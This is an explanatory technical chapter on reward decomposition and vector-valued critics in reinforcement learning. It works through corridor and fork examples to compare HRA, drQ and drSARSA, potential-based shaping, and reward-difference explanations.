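# Critics That Record Where Value Comes From: Reward Decomposition, General Value Functions and Vector-Valued Estimates

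## What a single value estimate records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. These rewards often come late, as when a robot has to cross a building to reach its charger. Most reinforcement-learning systems therefore include a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. The critic usually returns a single number, which doesn't show which rewards it counts. An estimate of 7 may mean a modest reward nearby or a larger one with a penalty on the way. Other critics keep several numbers, such as one for each kind of reward or one for each place where the agent collects it. These critics preserve more information about why a situation is worth reaching, but they take more work to build and train.

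### States, rewards and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, and the agent picks an action a according to its policy π, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

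What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The reward on the next transition counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end and favours reward that comes sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

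The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return if the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows the policy. Both depend on the policy, so a state next to a pile of gold has no value if the policy always moves the agent away from the gold.

Since the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

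V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E stands for the average over whatever is random in the agent's choice and the environment's response.

### A corridor with food and a shock

An example corridor has four cells, A, K, D and F, from left to right. The agent starts in A, and its policy is always to step right. Entering K gives no reward. Entering D gives the agent a shock, with a reward of −2. Entering F gives it food, with a reward of +10, and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and nothing is random.

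We can compute the values by applying the Bellman equation backward from the end. From D the next step brings the food, so V(D) = 10. From K the next step brings the shock and leaves the agent in D, so V(K) = −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. From A the next step brings nothing and leaves the agent in K, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

The agent gets a shock when it enters D, yet D has the highest value of the three cells. The shock comes on the step into D, so it counts towards V(K). Once the agent is in D, the shock is over and only the food lies ahead. The corridor makes it easy to see the mistake of confusing reward with value, which Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists first among the practical pitfalls of this kind of learning.

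Action values work the same way. If the agent in K could also turn back to A, that action would be worth 0.9 × 6.3 = 5.67, while going on is worth 7, so the critic's estimate for going on would be 1.33 higher.

A critic could instead apply the same arithmetic to food and shock separately. The result for each is its component value, the expected discounted sum of that part of the reward under the stated policy.

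| State | Food | Shock | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | −1.8 | 6.3 |
| K | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The corridor has two versions. In one, K holds a key that the agent picks up as it steps in, and the door into D stays shut without the key. In the other, K is empty and the door is always open. If we carry an agent over K and set it down in front of the door, it walks on to the food in the version without a key but is stuck in the version with one.

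### How bootstrapping passes on a number without its origin

The calculation above used the layout of the corridor. A learning agent usually has no such map and must estimate values from experience. In the Monte Carlo method, the agent waits until the episode ends, adds up the rewards it received and adjusts its estimates towards that total. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, it adjusts its estimates after every step, using its own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards it has not yet seen. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the two as the field's foundational paradigms. Sutton, who gave TD learning its general form, traced it to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which corrected its evaluation of one position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next.

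The TD update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a target made of the actual reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Using one learned estimate as part of the training target for another is bootstrapping.

The agent walks the corridor with every estimate starting at 0. We use α = 1 to keep the arithmetic short, so each update sets the estimate equal to its target.

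| After episode | V(A) | V(K) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7 | 10 |

On the first walk, K's value becomes −2 from the shock and D's becomes 10 from the food. On the second, A's target is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, so for one episode the start of the corridor looks like a place to avoid. On the same walk, K's target becomes −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, which combines the shock and the food in one number. On the third walk, A's target is 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the shock and the food affect it only through K's combined value.

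Different rewards could also give K a value of 7. Suppose the corridor had no food or shock, only a prize of +7 on entering D, where the episode ended. K would again be worth 7 and A 6.3, so nobody could tell the two corridors apart from those two estimates. A person with the whole table and a map could, because D is worth 10 in the original corridor and 0 in this one.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give a similar case with a drone that must choose between two paths. One leads past four coins worth 1 point each, and the other leads to a single chest worth 4 points. With a discount of 0.95, the action values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. These values are close, although the coin path gives rewards steadily from the second step and the chest path gives none until the fifth.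 Towers and colleagues prove that a list of expected rewards, one for each future step, always adds up to the ordinary action value. The list cannot be recovered from the action value, because many lists have the same sum.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that the missing information generally can't be recovered from a finished agent. In its example, a starting state has two branches, and on each the agent chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, with no discounting. Both branches are worth 2, so the start is worth 2 whichever branch the agent expects to take. The paper's theorem covers only processes with more than one optimal policy. The corridor has only one, but its value of 7 still doesn't determine the mixture of rewards. The paper concludes that the agent has to collect the extra information while it trains, alongside the values.

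Anyone who has the trained agent and a simulator can recover part of this missing information by running the agent forward and logging what it collects. In the corridor, three steps would be enough. But the log describes what happens when the agent acts, whereas the value estimate reflects what happened in training, and the two can differ. Yau and colleagues show this in blackjack with an agent that had learned from a small, fixed set of past hands. The agent overestimated its chance of going bust after taking another card, so it stopped drawing early. A forward simulation gives the real odds of going bust but not the inflated odds on which the agent based its choice.

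### The critic trains the actor

Some agents use their value estimates directly, taking the action with the highest Q. In an actor-critic method, a separate component, the actor, holds the policy and chooses the actions, and the critic's TD error trains it. A positive error makes the action just taken more likely, and a negative error makes it less likely. The actor's training signal is therefore also one number per step, with food and shock already mixed.

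Once training is over, the actor can work without the critic. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, use this in control tasks where observations reach the agent some steps late. They train the critics on the true states, which become known only in hindsight, and give the actor only the delayed observations. The critics can rely on information that the actor will never have because they are not needed at deployment.

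Language model developers often discard the critic too. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm widely used to train language models on human feedback, produces a value model as well as the model that writes the text. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observed that most researchers and engineers deployed only the writing model and often did not even save the value model. They used the value model to guide a search over possible next words, which raised the success rate at continuing gloomy prompts in a positive tone by 34 percentage points over the writing model alone. So a critic can be useful at run time if developers keep it. Likewise, a critic that divides the value of a state into several outputs can't help anyone understand a deployed agent if only the actor was shipped.

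### Three questions about a value

"Where does this value come from?" can mean at least three things, and a design that addresses one may not address the others.

A single value estimate doesn't record which kinds of reward it combines. For A, these are 8.1 of food and −1.8 of shock. This breakdown is usually what a person wants when asking why an agent prefers one action to another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) points out that two ordinary action values show how strong the preference is but not the gains and losses behind it.

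**Where does the agent collect it?** A's value is made up of 8.1 from F and −1.8 from D. Splitting it by kind of reward gives the same figures, because each kind of reward in this corridor has its own cell. If K also held food worth +1, the two splits would differ. The food value of A would rise to 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, with 1 from K and 8.1 from F. Yau and colleagues, who split values by state, treat the split by kind of reward as different and complementary, and note that a critic could do both.

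**Which intermediate state makes the reward obtainable?** The agent may collect no reward in that state itself. In the key version of the corridor, K is an instrumental subgoal, a state worth reaching only because it makes later reward obtainable. In the bare version, K is just a cell on the way. A full answer to this third question would therefore name K only in the key version.

A value can also be split by time, in combination with any of these. The drone's two paths differ mainly in when their rewards arrive, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits a value by both kind of reward and time step. For A, this would show a shock on the second step and food on the third.

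### Four kinds of cost

The first drawback of recording more is that it takes more outputs and compute. Splitting food from shock doubles the number of estimates in the corridor, which is trivial, and in a neural network the extra outputs, or heads, can share all the earlier layers. Other records grow faster. A table with an entry for every pair of states grows with the square of the number of states. The method of Towers and colleagues needs one output for each future reward it predicts and one more for everything beyond, so they also offer a coarser version in which each output covers several steps. Six outputs that each cover five steps reach as far ahead as thirty that each cover one, but they don't show on which of the five steps a reward falls.

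Each estimate also needs enough relevant data. If the shock came on only one walk in a hundred, the shock estimate would be based on a hundredth as many events as the food estimate. A critic needs still more data if it must also learn about policies the agent is not following. In their Atari tests, Towers and colleagues reduced this need by retraining existing agents instead of starting from scratch.

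Another concern is stability, meaning whether training settles on the right numbers. Bootstrapping turns errors in one estimate into errors in the targets of others, and a critic with many estimates has more places where this can happen. The total can also be right when the parts are wrong. For example, a critic that put K at 12 for food and −5 for shock would still have the correct sum, 7. When Towers and colleagues trained their list of rewards only on the error of its sum, the entries did not converge to the right values, so they had to give each entry its own target.

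The last drawback, labelling, requires more work from people than from machines. To learn component values, the agent must receive its reward at every step as a list with one entry for each kind. Someone must choose the kinds and build an environment that provides these lists. In the corridor this takes no effort, since food and shock arrive on different steps. If both arrived on entering F and the environment gave only a total reward of 8, the agent could not distinguish 10 − 2 from 8 + 0.

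## Component values and the policy they assume

When the environment returns its reward as a list, we can write the critic's values as a list too. The vector reward is the list of components rᵢ, which sum to the ordinary reward r. The component action value Qᵢ(s, a) is the ordinary action value with rᵢ in place of r, and the vector Q is the list of the Qᵢ. In the corridor, stepping right from K has a vector Q of (9, −2) for food and shock.

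The entries add up to the ordinary action value. With rᵢ(t) for component i on step t, the proof takes one line:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ rᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The middle step swaps the two sums and uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even when the components depend on one another, as they do in a corridor where the agent can't reach the food without the shock. Only the final addition has to be linear, so each component can be a complicated, non-linear function of the state, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022).

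Every average in the proof is taken under the same policy. That policy can be good, bad or random, but the proof fails if the food value is computed under one policy and the shock value under another. The components must also use the same discount factor.

### Three choices of next action

An agent that learns while it acts has no fixed policy to evaluate. Q-learning, the standard method for learning the action values of the best policy, uses the value of the best action at the next state in its TD target. With a vector Q, "best" can mean best for one component or best for the sum. Sarsa, named after the sequence it learns from (state, action, reward, state, action), instead uses the value of the action the agent takes next.

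In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, set out these options as variants of one algorithm. In every variant the agent takes the action with the highest sum of component values, apart from some random moves for exploration, and it updates each component by

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The variants differ only in a′, the action that stands in for the agent's future behaviour.

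| Method | a′ in the target for component i | Policy that the component value assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | the action with the highest Qᵢ(s′, a′), which can differ between components | the best policy for component i alone |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | the action with the highest sum Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) | the best policy for the total reward |
| Decomposed reward Sarsa (drSARSA) | the action the agent takes in s′ | the policy followed in training, random moves included |

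drSARSA goes back to *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in which Russell and Zimdars (2003) built one agent out of several subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and passes its action values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Since the arbitrator receives a value for every action, it can choose a compromise that no subagent ranks first. It couldn't do this if the subagents only recommended actions.

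Russell and Zimdars found that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent learns by Sarsa, while local Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour. A subagent that runs Q-learning computes its values as if it would choose all later actions, although the arbitrator chooses them. Russell and Zimdars called this error the "illusion of control", a term that *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses. HRA (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) has the same flaw when each head takes its own maximum.

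### Twelve coins or a fork

Suppose an agent in state X can either take 12 coins immediately, which ends the episode, or move to a fork. At the fork, one path leads to food and the other to water. Each is worth +10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the critic has separate heads for coins, food and water.

HRA's food head takes its maximum on the food path and its water head takes its maximum on the water path, so both have a value of 10 at the fork. One step earlier, each has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent can walk down only one path, so the move to the fork is worth 9, but HRA values it at 9 + 9 = 18 and passes up the coins.

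drQ uses one next action for all the heads. If that action is the food path, the food head's target at X is 9 and the water head's is 0. The sum is 9, and the agent takes the coins.

| Method | Food value of moving | Water value of moving | Sum | Choice in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9 | 9 | 18 | move |
| drQ, tie goes to food | 9 | 0 | 9 | coins |
| drQ, tie goes to water | 0 | 9 | 9 | coins |
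| drSARSA, tie goes to food, 10% random moves | 8.55 | 0.45 | 9 | coins |

The two paths have equal value, so the task doesn't determine whether drQ should learn (9, 0) or (0, 9). The result may depend on the order of the actions in the program or on a small error in a neural network. Raising the food reward to 10.01 would make the split (9.009, 0), and raising the water reward instead would make it (0, 9.009). A 0.1% change in one reward can therefore move all the value from one component to the other while barely changing the total.

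The drSARSA row shows a different distortion. The agent picks a path at random a tenth of the time, and half of those picks lead to water, so the water head learns a value of 0.45. If the random moves stop after training, this agent will never drink, but the estimate will still be 0.45. Juozapaitis and colleagues add that reducing exploration doesn't fully solve the problem, because the critic also needs accurate values for actions the agent rarely prefers.

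### Why the agent can get stuck

HRA's error can also stop an agent from ever reaching a reward. Suppose the agent in K can turn back to A, where it can only move right. HRA's food head assigns turning back a value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, since the agent could return from A and walk on to the food. The shock head assigns it 0, since a policy that only avoided shocks would never enter D. The total for turning back is 7.29, which is higher than the 9 − 2 = 7 for going on, so the agent moves back and forth between K and A and never reaches the food. Under the best single policy, turning back is worth only 5.67, which is less than going on.

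*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls a state like K an attractor and attributes it to the order in which HRA adds and maximizes. HRA takes the maximum for each head and then adds the results, whereas the correct target adds the heads' values for each action and then takes the maximum. The sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and it is larger wherever no single action is best for every head. HRA therefore overestimates most where its components conflict.

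A lower discount factor can end the deadlock. At 0.8, going on from K scores 6 and turning back scores 5.12, so the agent reaches the food. For deterministic tasks with four reversible moves and no negative rewards, Laroche and colleagues prove that a discount factor of at most 1/3 prevents attractors. However, an agent with a factor that low gives almost no weight to distant rewards.

They tested this in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. With separate maxima and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At 0.4 it played almost optimally. An agent using drQ's rule at 0.9 also played almost optimally and coped much better with noisy rewards.

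drQ's rule avoids attractors because it amounts to ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. Every head uses the same a′, so the targets sum to r + γΣᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′), and a′ is the action that maximises Σᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′). Laroche and colleagues use this to prove that the agent converges to the optimal policy when every head receives the full state. They have no such guarantee for heads that receive only part of it. For instance, a food head with no input about water can't predict when the agent will take the water path. The Pac-Boy heads had partial inputs, but training still converged in every case the researchers tried.

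### Checking learned components against exact ones

A proof about the sum does not show that each component value is correct. Juozapaitis and colleagues supplied the missing proof for drQ, whose update rule they took from a 2004 algorithm by Kok and Vlassis for teams of cooperating agents. Their theorem covers critics that store values in a table. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink at the usual rate for Q-learning, each component value converges with probability 1 to its true value under the optimal policy.

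The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on each update shrinking the distance to the correct values. drQ's component updates don't seem to have this property early in training, when the action with the highest sum keeps changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the component updates acquire it after a finite number of updates. Their theorem is worded as if there were only one optimal policy, so it doesn't determine the split at the fork.

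The researchers also measured the accuracy of learned components in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures, each kind with its own reward component. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. At intervals during training, they took each agent's greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest sum of component values. The grid is small enough that they could compute the policy's true component values exactly from the known rules. They then averaged the absolute differences between the true and learned values.

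The differences fell almost to zero for the neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA, and both agents learned the optimal route. HRA's differences stayed large, and it failed the task. In a cell directly below a treasure, its agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Stepping up would have won the treasure but ended the episode, while hitting the wall left the gold within reach. HRA's gold head counted gold that the agent never collected, and its treasure head still counted the treasure. The corridor agent that turns back in K makes the same mistake.

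drSARSA did better here than the objection about random moves would suggest. Its agent still made a random move 10% of the time at the end of training, yet its components came close to those of the greedy policy. That may not carry over to larger tasks. Cliffworld's critics took only the agent's position as input and worked much like tables, and few environments allow anyone to compute exact values for comparison. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues could compare only behaviour. The drQ and drSARSA agents landed safely, while HRA's policy kept getting worse.

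### What HRA achieved in Ms. Pac-Man

Van Seijen and colleagues designed HRA to speed up learning. They reasoned that one component usually depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier to learn than the total. In their first test, an agent collected five pieces of fruit on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit positions. HRA, with one head for each position, clearly outperformed Q-learning with the same neural network (a deep Q-network, or DQN).

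HRA did best there with a target that averages the values of the possible next actions instead of taking their maximum, so each head learned the value of its component under a uniformly random policy. Because all the heads assume the same policy, their sum is the correct value of the total reward under that policy. At the fork, this gives 4.5 for food and 4.5 for water, and the agent correctly takes the coins. Acting on these values is better than moving at random but can be far from optimal. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which the agent would avoid because its values assume random steps that could take it over the edge.

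The agent that played the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man also relied on the random policy. It learned nearly 1,800 general value functions, which are value functions for freely chosen signals. Each one estimated how well random moves would bring Ms. Pac-Man to one location on a map. The agent valued an object by multiplying the estimate for its location by a weight for its type.

| Ms. Pac-Man score in 2017 | Standard start | Random start |
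|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human baseline | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier system | 6,673 | 2,251 |

The human baseline was well below the highest recorded human score of 266,330. The result is good evidence for splitting the reward but little evidence for separate maxima, which this agent didn't use.

The agent also needed a lot of knowledge about the game. Van Seijen and colleagues extracted the positions of Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts, the fruit and the pellets from the screen. They gave each object its own reward function, added a penalty for touching a ghost, and kept separate value functions for each of the four maps. They also rescaled the heads before adding them, because the ghost values otherwise outweighed those of the last few pellets. A3C, an actor-critic method, scored 2,423 with the extracted positions and 2,168 from the raw pixels, so the positions alone didn't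 explain the agent's score.

### Actor-critic versions

Finding the action with the highest sum is difficult when actions are continuous, like the torques on a robot's joints. In an actor-critic method, the actor supplies a′, so all the heads can evaluate the actor's policy and their values sum to its total value. In *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a two-legged robot this way with six reward components, including ones for forward steps, torque and falls. They used the actor's action instead of HRA's separate maxima so that every head would evaluate the same policy. The actor also settles ties. If it takes each path at the fork half the time, the heads converge to 4.5 and 4.5, the correct values for that policy.

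MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into a general method. The designer gives the critic one output per component, updates each output as the algorithm normally would but with that component's reward, and adds the outputs together to train the actor. They applied the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus has its own output because the value that trains the actor includes it.

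A direct translation of SAC into decomposed form did significantly worse than the original across eight control tasks. This was partly because SAC limits overestimation by keeping two critics and using the lower estimate. Suppose one critic gives K 10 for food and −3 for shock, totaling 7, and the other gives 9 and −1.5, totaling 7.5. Taking the lower number for each component gives 9 and −3, which total 6, less than either critic's total. MacGlashan and colleagues got better results by taking every component from the critic with the lower total, here 10 and −3. With this change and a method for handling conflicts between the heads' training signals, the decomposed version slightly outperformed SAC on average, though its scores varied more.

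Recent robot controllers use component values in PPO. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives each reward component its own head, TD error and advantage, which estimates how much better an action was than the critic predicted. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) sorts the rewards of a legged robot with an arm into three groups, with a critic for each. It rescales the three advantages before adding them, so the sum no longer measures the advantage for the original total reward.

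Keeping the components separate doesn't have to reduce performance. *Momba* (2026) compares a critic that learns a distribution of returns for each component with one that learns a single distribution for the combined reward, and finds almost identical results.

### Critics that lag behind the actor

Even a critic that evaluates the actor's policy can lag behind the current policy, because the critic's target changes as the actor learns. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) includes the resulting "critic tracking error" in its analysis of PPO.

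The lag is larger when developers train language models asynchronously, with some machines generating responses while others update the model, because a response may then come from a version of the model that is many updates old. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, prove that the standard training target moves the critic towards the value of the old policy. This error carries over into the actor's training signal. In their measurements, the gap was largest near the start of a response, where most of the text was still to come and the old and current policies could diverge most.

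For each token in a response, the classical correction divides the new policy's probability of choosing it by the old policy's. It then weights each TD error by the product of these ratios along the response. This works badly when the only reward comes at the end of a long response. A short correction never reaches the reward directly, and in a long one the product of many ratios, each capped at 1, shrinks the reward's weight towards zero. BRACE multiplies the ratios over only a limited stretch after each position and then uses the actual final reward. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of multi-step search tasks, it scored 9.8% higher in relative terms than the strongest alternative. Training stayed stable with responses 50 updates old.

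Component heads trained on old responses would have the same problem as BRACE's single-value critic, and their sum might not reveal it. Suppose the old policy took the food path at the fork and the new one takes the water path. The heads still give (9, 0) for the move, so their total of 9 is correct for the new policy even though both components are wrong.

A critic can also average over environments whose true values differ. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train on many versions of a task at once, such as different levels of a game. One shared critic tends to underestimate values on easy levels and overestimate them on hard ones, which can make poor actions look good on easy levels and good actions look poor on hard ones. Liu, Meng and colleagues kept the shared actor but gave the critic the identity of the level each sample came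 from. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, a critic with a separate head for each level raised the average normalised return on unseen levels by 40.8%.

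## Choosing the components and explaining choices with them

The methods in the previous section all start from a reward that is already a list of components. Someone has to choose that list, and infinitely many lists add up to the same reward. In the corridor, we could label the final reward of 10 as +15 of food and −5 of shock. The value of K would then be 13.5 for food and −6.5 for shock instead of 9 and −2, and the total would still be 7. These are the exact component values for the new list. The agent would also behave as before, so watching it can't show which list is right.

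An explanation in terms of components therefore depends on how the reward is split, and some splits are useless. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples with two components. Each could hold half of every reward, or one could hold all of it and the other nothing. One could also hold the reward plus an arbitrary function f, and the other −f, which allows infinitely many splits because f can be anything. To get a useful split, we need either a designer who names the components or an extra criterion that an algorithm can optimise.

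### Components that a designer names

Designers often write a reward function as a sum of terms with separate purposes, and these terms can serve as the components. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) let programmers label each reward in their code. In their test, an agent collects fruit on a grid, and the game ends if lightning strikes the agent. They used nine labels, one for lightning and one for each fruit location. With a single label for all fruit, the values could show that the agent expects more fruit from moving right, but not which fruit it is heading for.

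The designer's rule gives a named component a clear meaning, but a reader who goes by the name alone can misread it. For example, a component called "safety" that penalises only collisions leaves out near misses. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the designer must know the reward structure before training, and that the component values don't show which features of the state matter. They address the second problem by learning a mask for each component that picks out the relevant parts of the state. Their Q-learning tests still took the component rewards from the environment.

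### Components that an algorithm learns

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for components that an agent can collect separately. Let Uᵢ(πⱼ) be the value of component i under the policy that is best for component j. Their method searches for the split with the highest

J = Σᵢ Uᵢ(πᵢ) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢ(πⱼ)

averaged over starting states. The first sum is large when every component is worth pursuing. The second is large when pursuing one component also brings in another, so it counts against the split.

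At the fork, one path leads to food and the other to water, each worth 10. If food and water are separate components, each is worth 10 under its own best policy and 0 under the other's, so J = 20. If each component holds half of every reward, either path gives each component 5, so J = 10 − 10 = 0. Putting all the reward into one component also gives J = 0.

Grimm and Singh use a neural network to divide the reward in each state among components. They tried it on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, each corner got its own. With two, the network split the grid into halves, and with three, it grouped the top corners together and separated the bottom ones. Whether two corners counted as the same kind of reward therefore depended on the number of components, which a person had set.

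Some training runs failed, including one that put all four corners into a single component. These runs had lower scores, so Grimm and Singh could train several times and keep the highest-scoring run. On three Atari games, the network usually assigned almost all of each reward to one component, and the components mostly matched regions of the screen. The method has to restart the environment from chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a physical robot.

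RD2 splits the reward using state features instead of policies. Each component should depend on as little state information as possible, and no component's features may be a subset of another's. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the agent gets +2 for reaching a treasure and −2 for running into a moving monster. The treasure reward depends on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the monster reward depends on those of the agent and the monster. Splitting the total reward into halves would make both components depend on all three positions. Putting the whole reward in one component would break the subset rule, because the other component would need no features and the empty set is a subset of every set.

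The algorithm received only the total reward, which is 0 both when nothing happens and when the agent reaches the treasure and hits the monster at the same time. After training, it predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster when both happened, and 0.11 and −0.15 when nothing happened. It could learn this split because each event also occurs alone. The split was less clean in the Atari game Gopher, where about a quarter of the predicted reward for catching a gopher went to the component for filling holes.

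In Grimm and Singh's method, a learned component is a group of rewards that the agent can pursue without collecting the rest. In RD2, it is a part of the reward that is predictable from its own small set of features. The components have no names in either method, so a person has to look at where each one is active and decide what to call it.

Neither criterion would separate food from shock in the basic corridor, where stepping right is the only action. All components share the same best policy, so every split into two gives J = 0. RD2 would reject the split because food and shock both depend only on the agent's position. People find the distinction obvious because they already know what food and shocks are.

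### A shaping component with a large value and no effect

Named components can mislead too, and the clearest case is potential-based shaping. When the real reward is far away, designers often add smaller rewards to guide the agent. A potential function Φ scores each state by how promising it looks, and each step earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any potential function, and that no other kind of addition does so in every environment.

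Suppose the critic has a separate head for F. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this identity to explain why the optimal policy doesn't change. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. It also vanishes in an endless task with a bounded potential and γ below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀) on every path, so the head converges to −Φ(s) under any policy. We can check this by putting −Φ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

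E[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)] = −Φ(s)

In the corridor, a designer might choose a potential of 4 for A, 6 for K, 8 for D, and 0 for F, where the episode ends.

| State | Φ | Shaping reward for stepping right | Value of the shaping head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 | −4 |
| K | 6 | 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 | −6 |
| D | 8 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −8 |

A bar chart for K would show 9 for food, −2 for shock and −6 for shaping. The shaping bar has no bearing on what the agent should do, even though it is three times as long as the shock bar and becomes more negative as the agent approaches the food. If we added a second action in K, turning back to A, its shaping reward would be 0.9 × 4 − 6 = −2.4 at once and 0.9 × −4 = −3.6 from then on, which also adds up to −6. The shaping head has the same value for both actions, so it doesn't affect which one is better.

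Shaping does matter while the agent is learning. If the head starts at 0 and the agent tries each action in K once with α = 1, the head's estimates are 1.2 for going on and −2.4 for turning back, which favours the food. This effect fades as the head converges. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a shaped agent makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial action values are based on the potential.

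The cancellation requires the exact formula. If the potential isn't zero at the end of an episode, no later step subtracts it, and the agent may come to prefer one ending over another. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) both include the condition that the final potential be zero. A potential that depends on the action as well as the state makes the head's value differ between actions. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent must then correct for the difference when it chooses an action.

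Leaving out γ also breaks the result. With a shaping reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the head for K converges to −5.2 for going on and −4.41 for turning back. Turning back now has the higher value, by 0.79, because a detour postpones the large negative reward at the end.

### Comparing two actions

Since a component can be large without affecting a choice, an explanation should compare actions. Erwig and colleagues introduced the reward difference explanation (RDX), which subtracts one list of component values from another:

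Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = **Q**(s, a₁) − **Q**(s, a₂)

Suppose the agent in K can turn back. The difference in food value between going on and turning back is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. The difference in shock value is −2 − (−1.62) = −0.38, which is small because turning back only delays the shock. The difference for a correct shaping head is 0. The three differences add up to 1.33, the agent's overall preference for going on.

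An RDX with many components can be hard to read, so Erwig and colleagues also defined the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose a delivery robot prefers a short route to a long one, with differences of +4 for speed, +3 for battery, +1 for comfort and −5 for collisions. The MSX is speed and battery, which total +7 and so outweigh the −5. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a matching set of disadvantages.

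1. The disadvantage d is the total size of the negative differences, here 5.
2. The positive set is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds d. Speed alone gives 4, and speed with comfort gives exactly 5, which isn't enough. Speed and battery give 7, so the set is {4, 3}.
3. The just-insufficient advantage v is the sum of the positive set without its smallest member, here 7 − 3 = 4.
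4. The negative set is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds v. Here it is {−5}.

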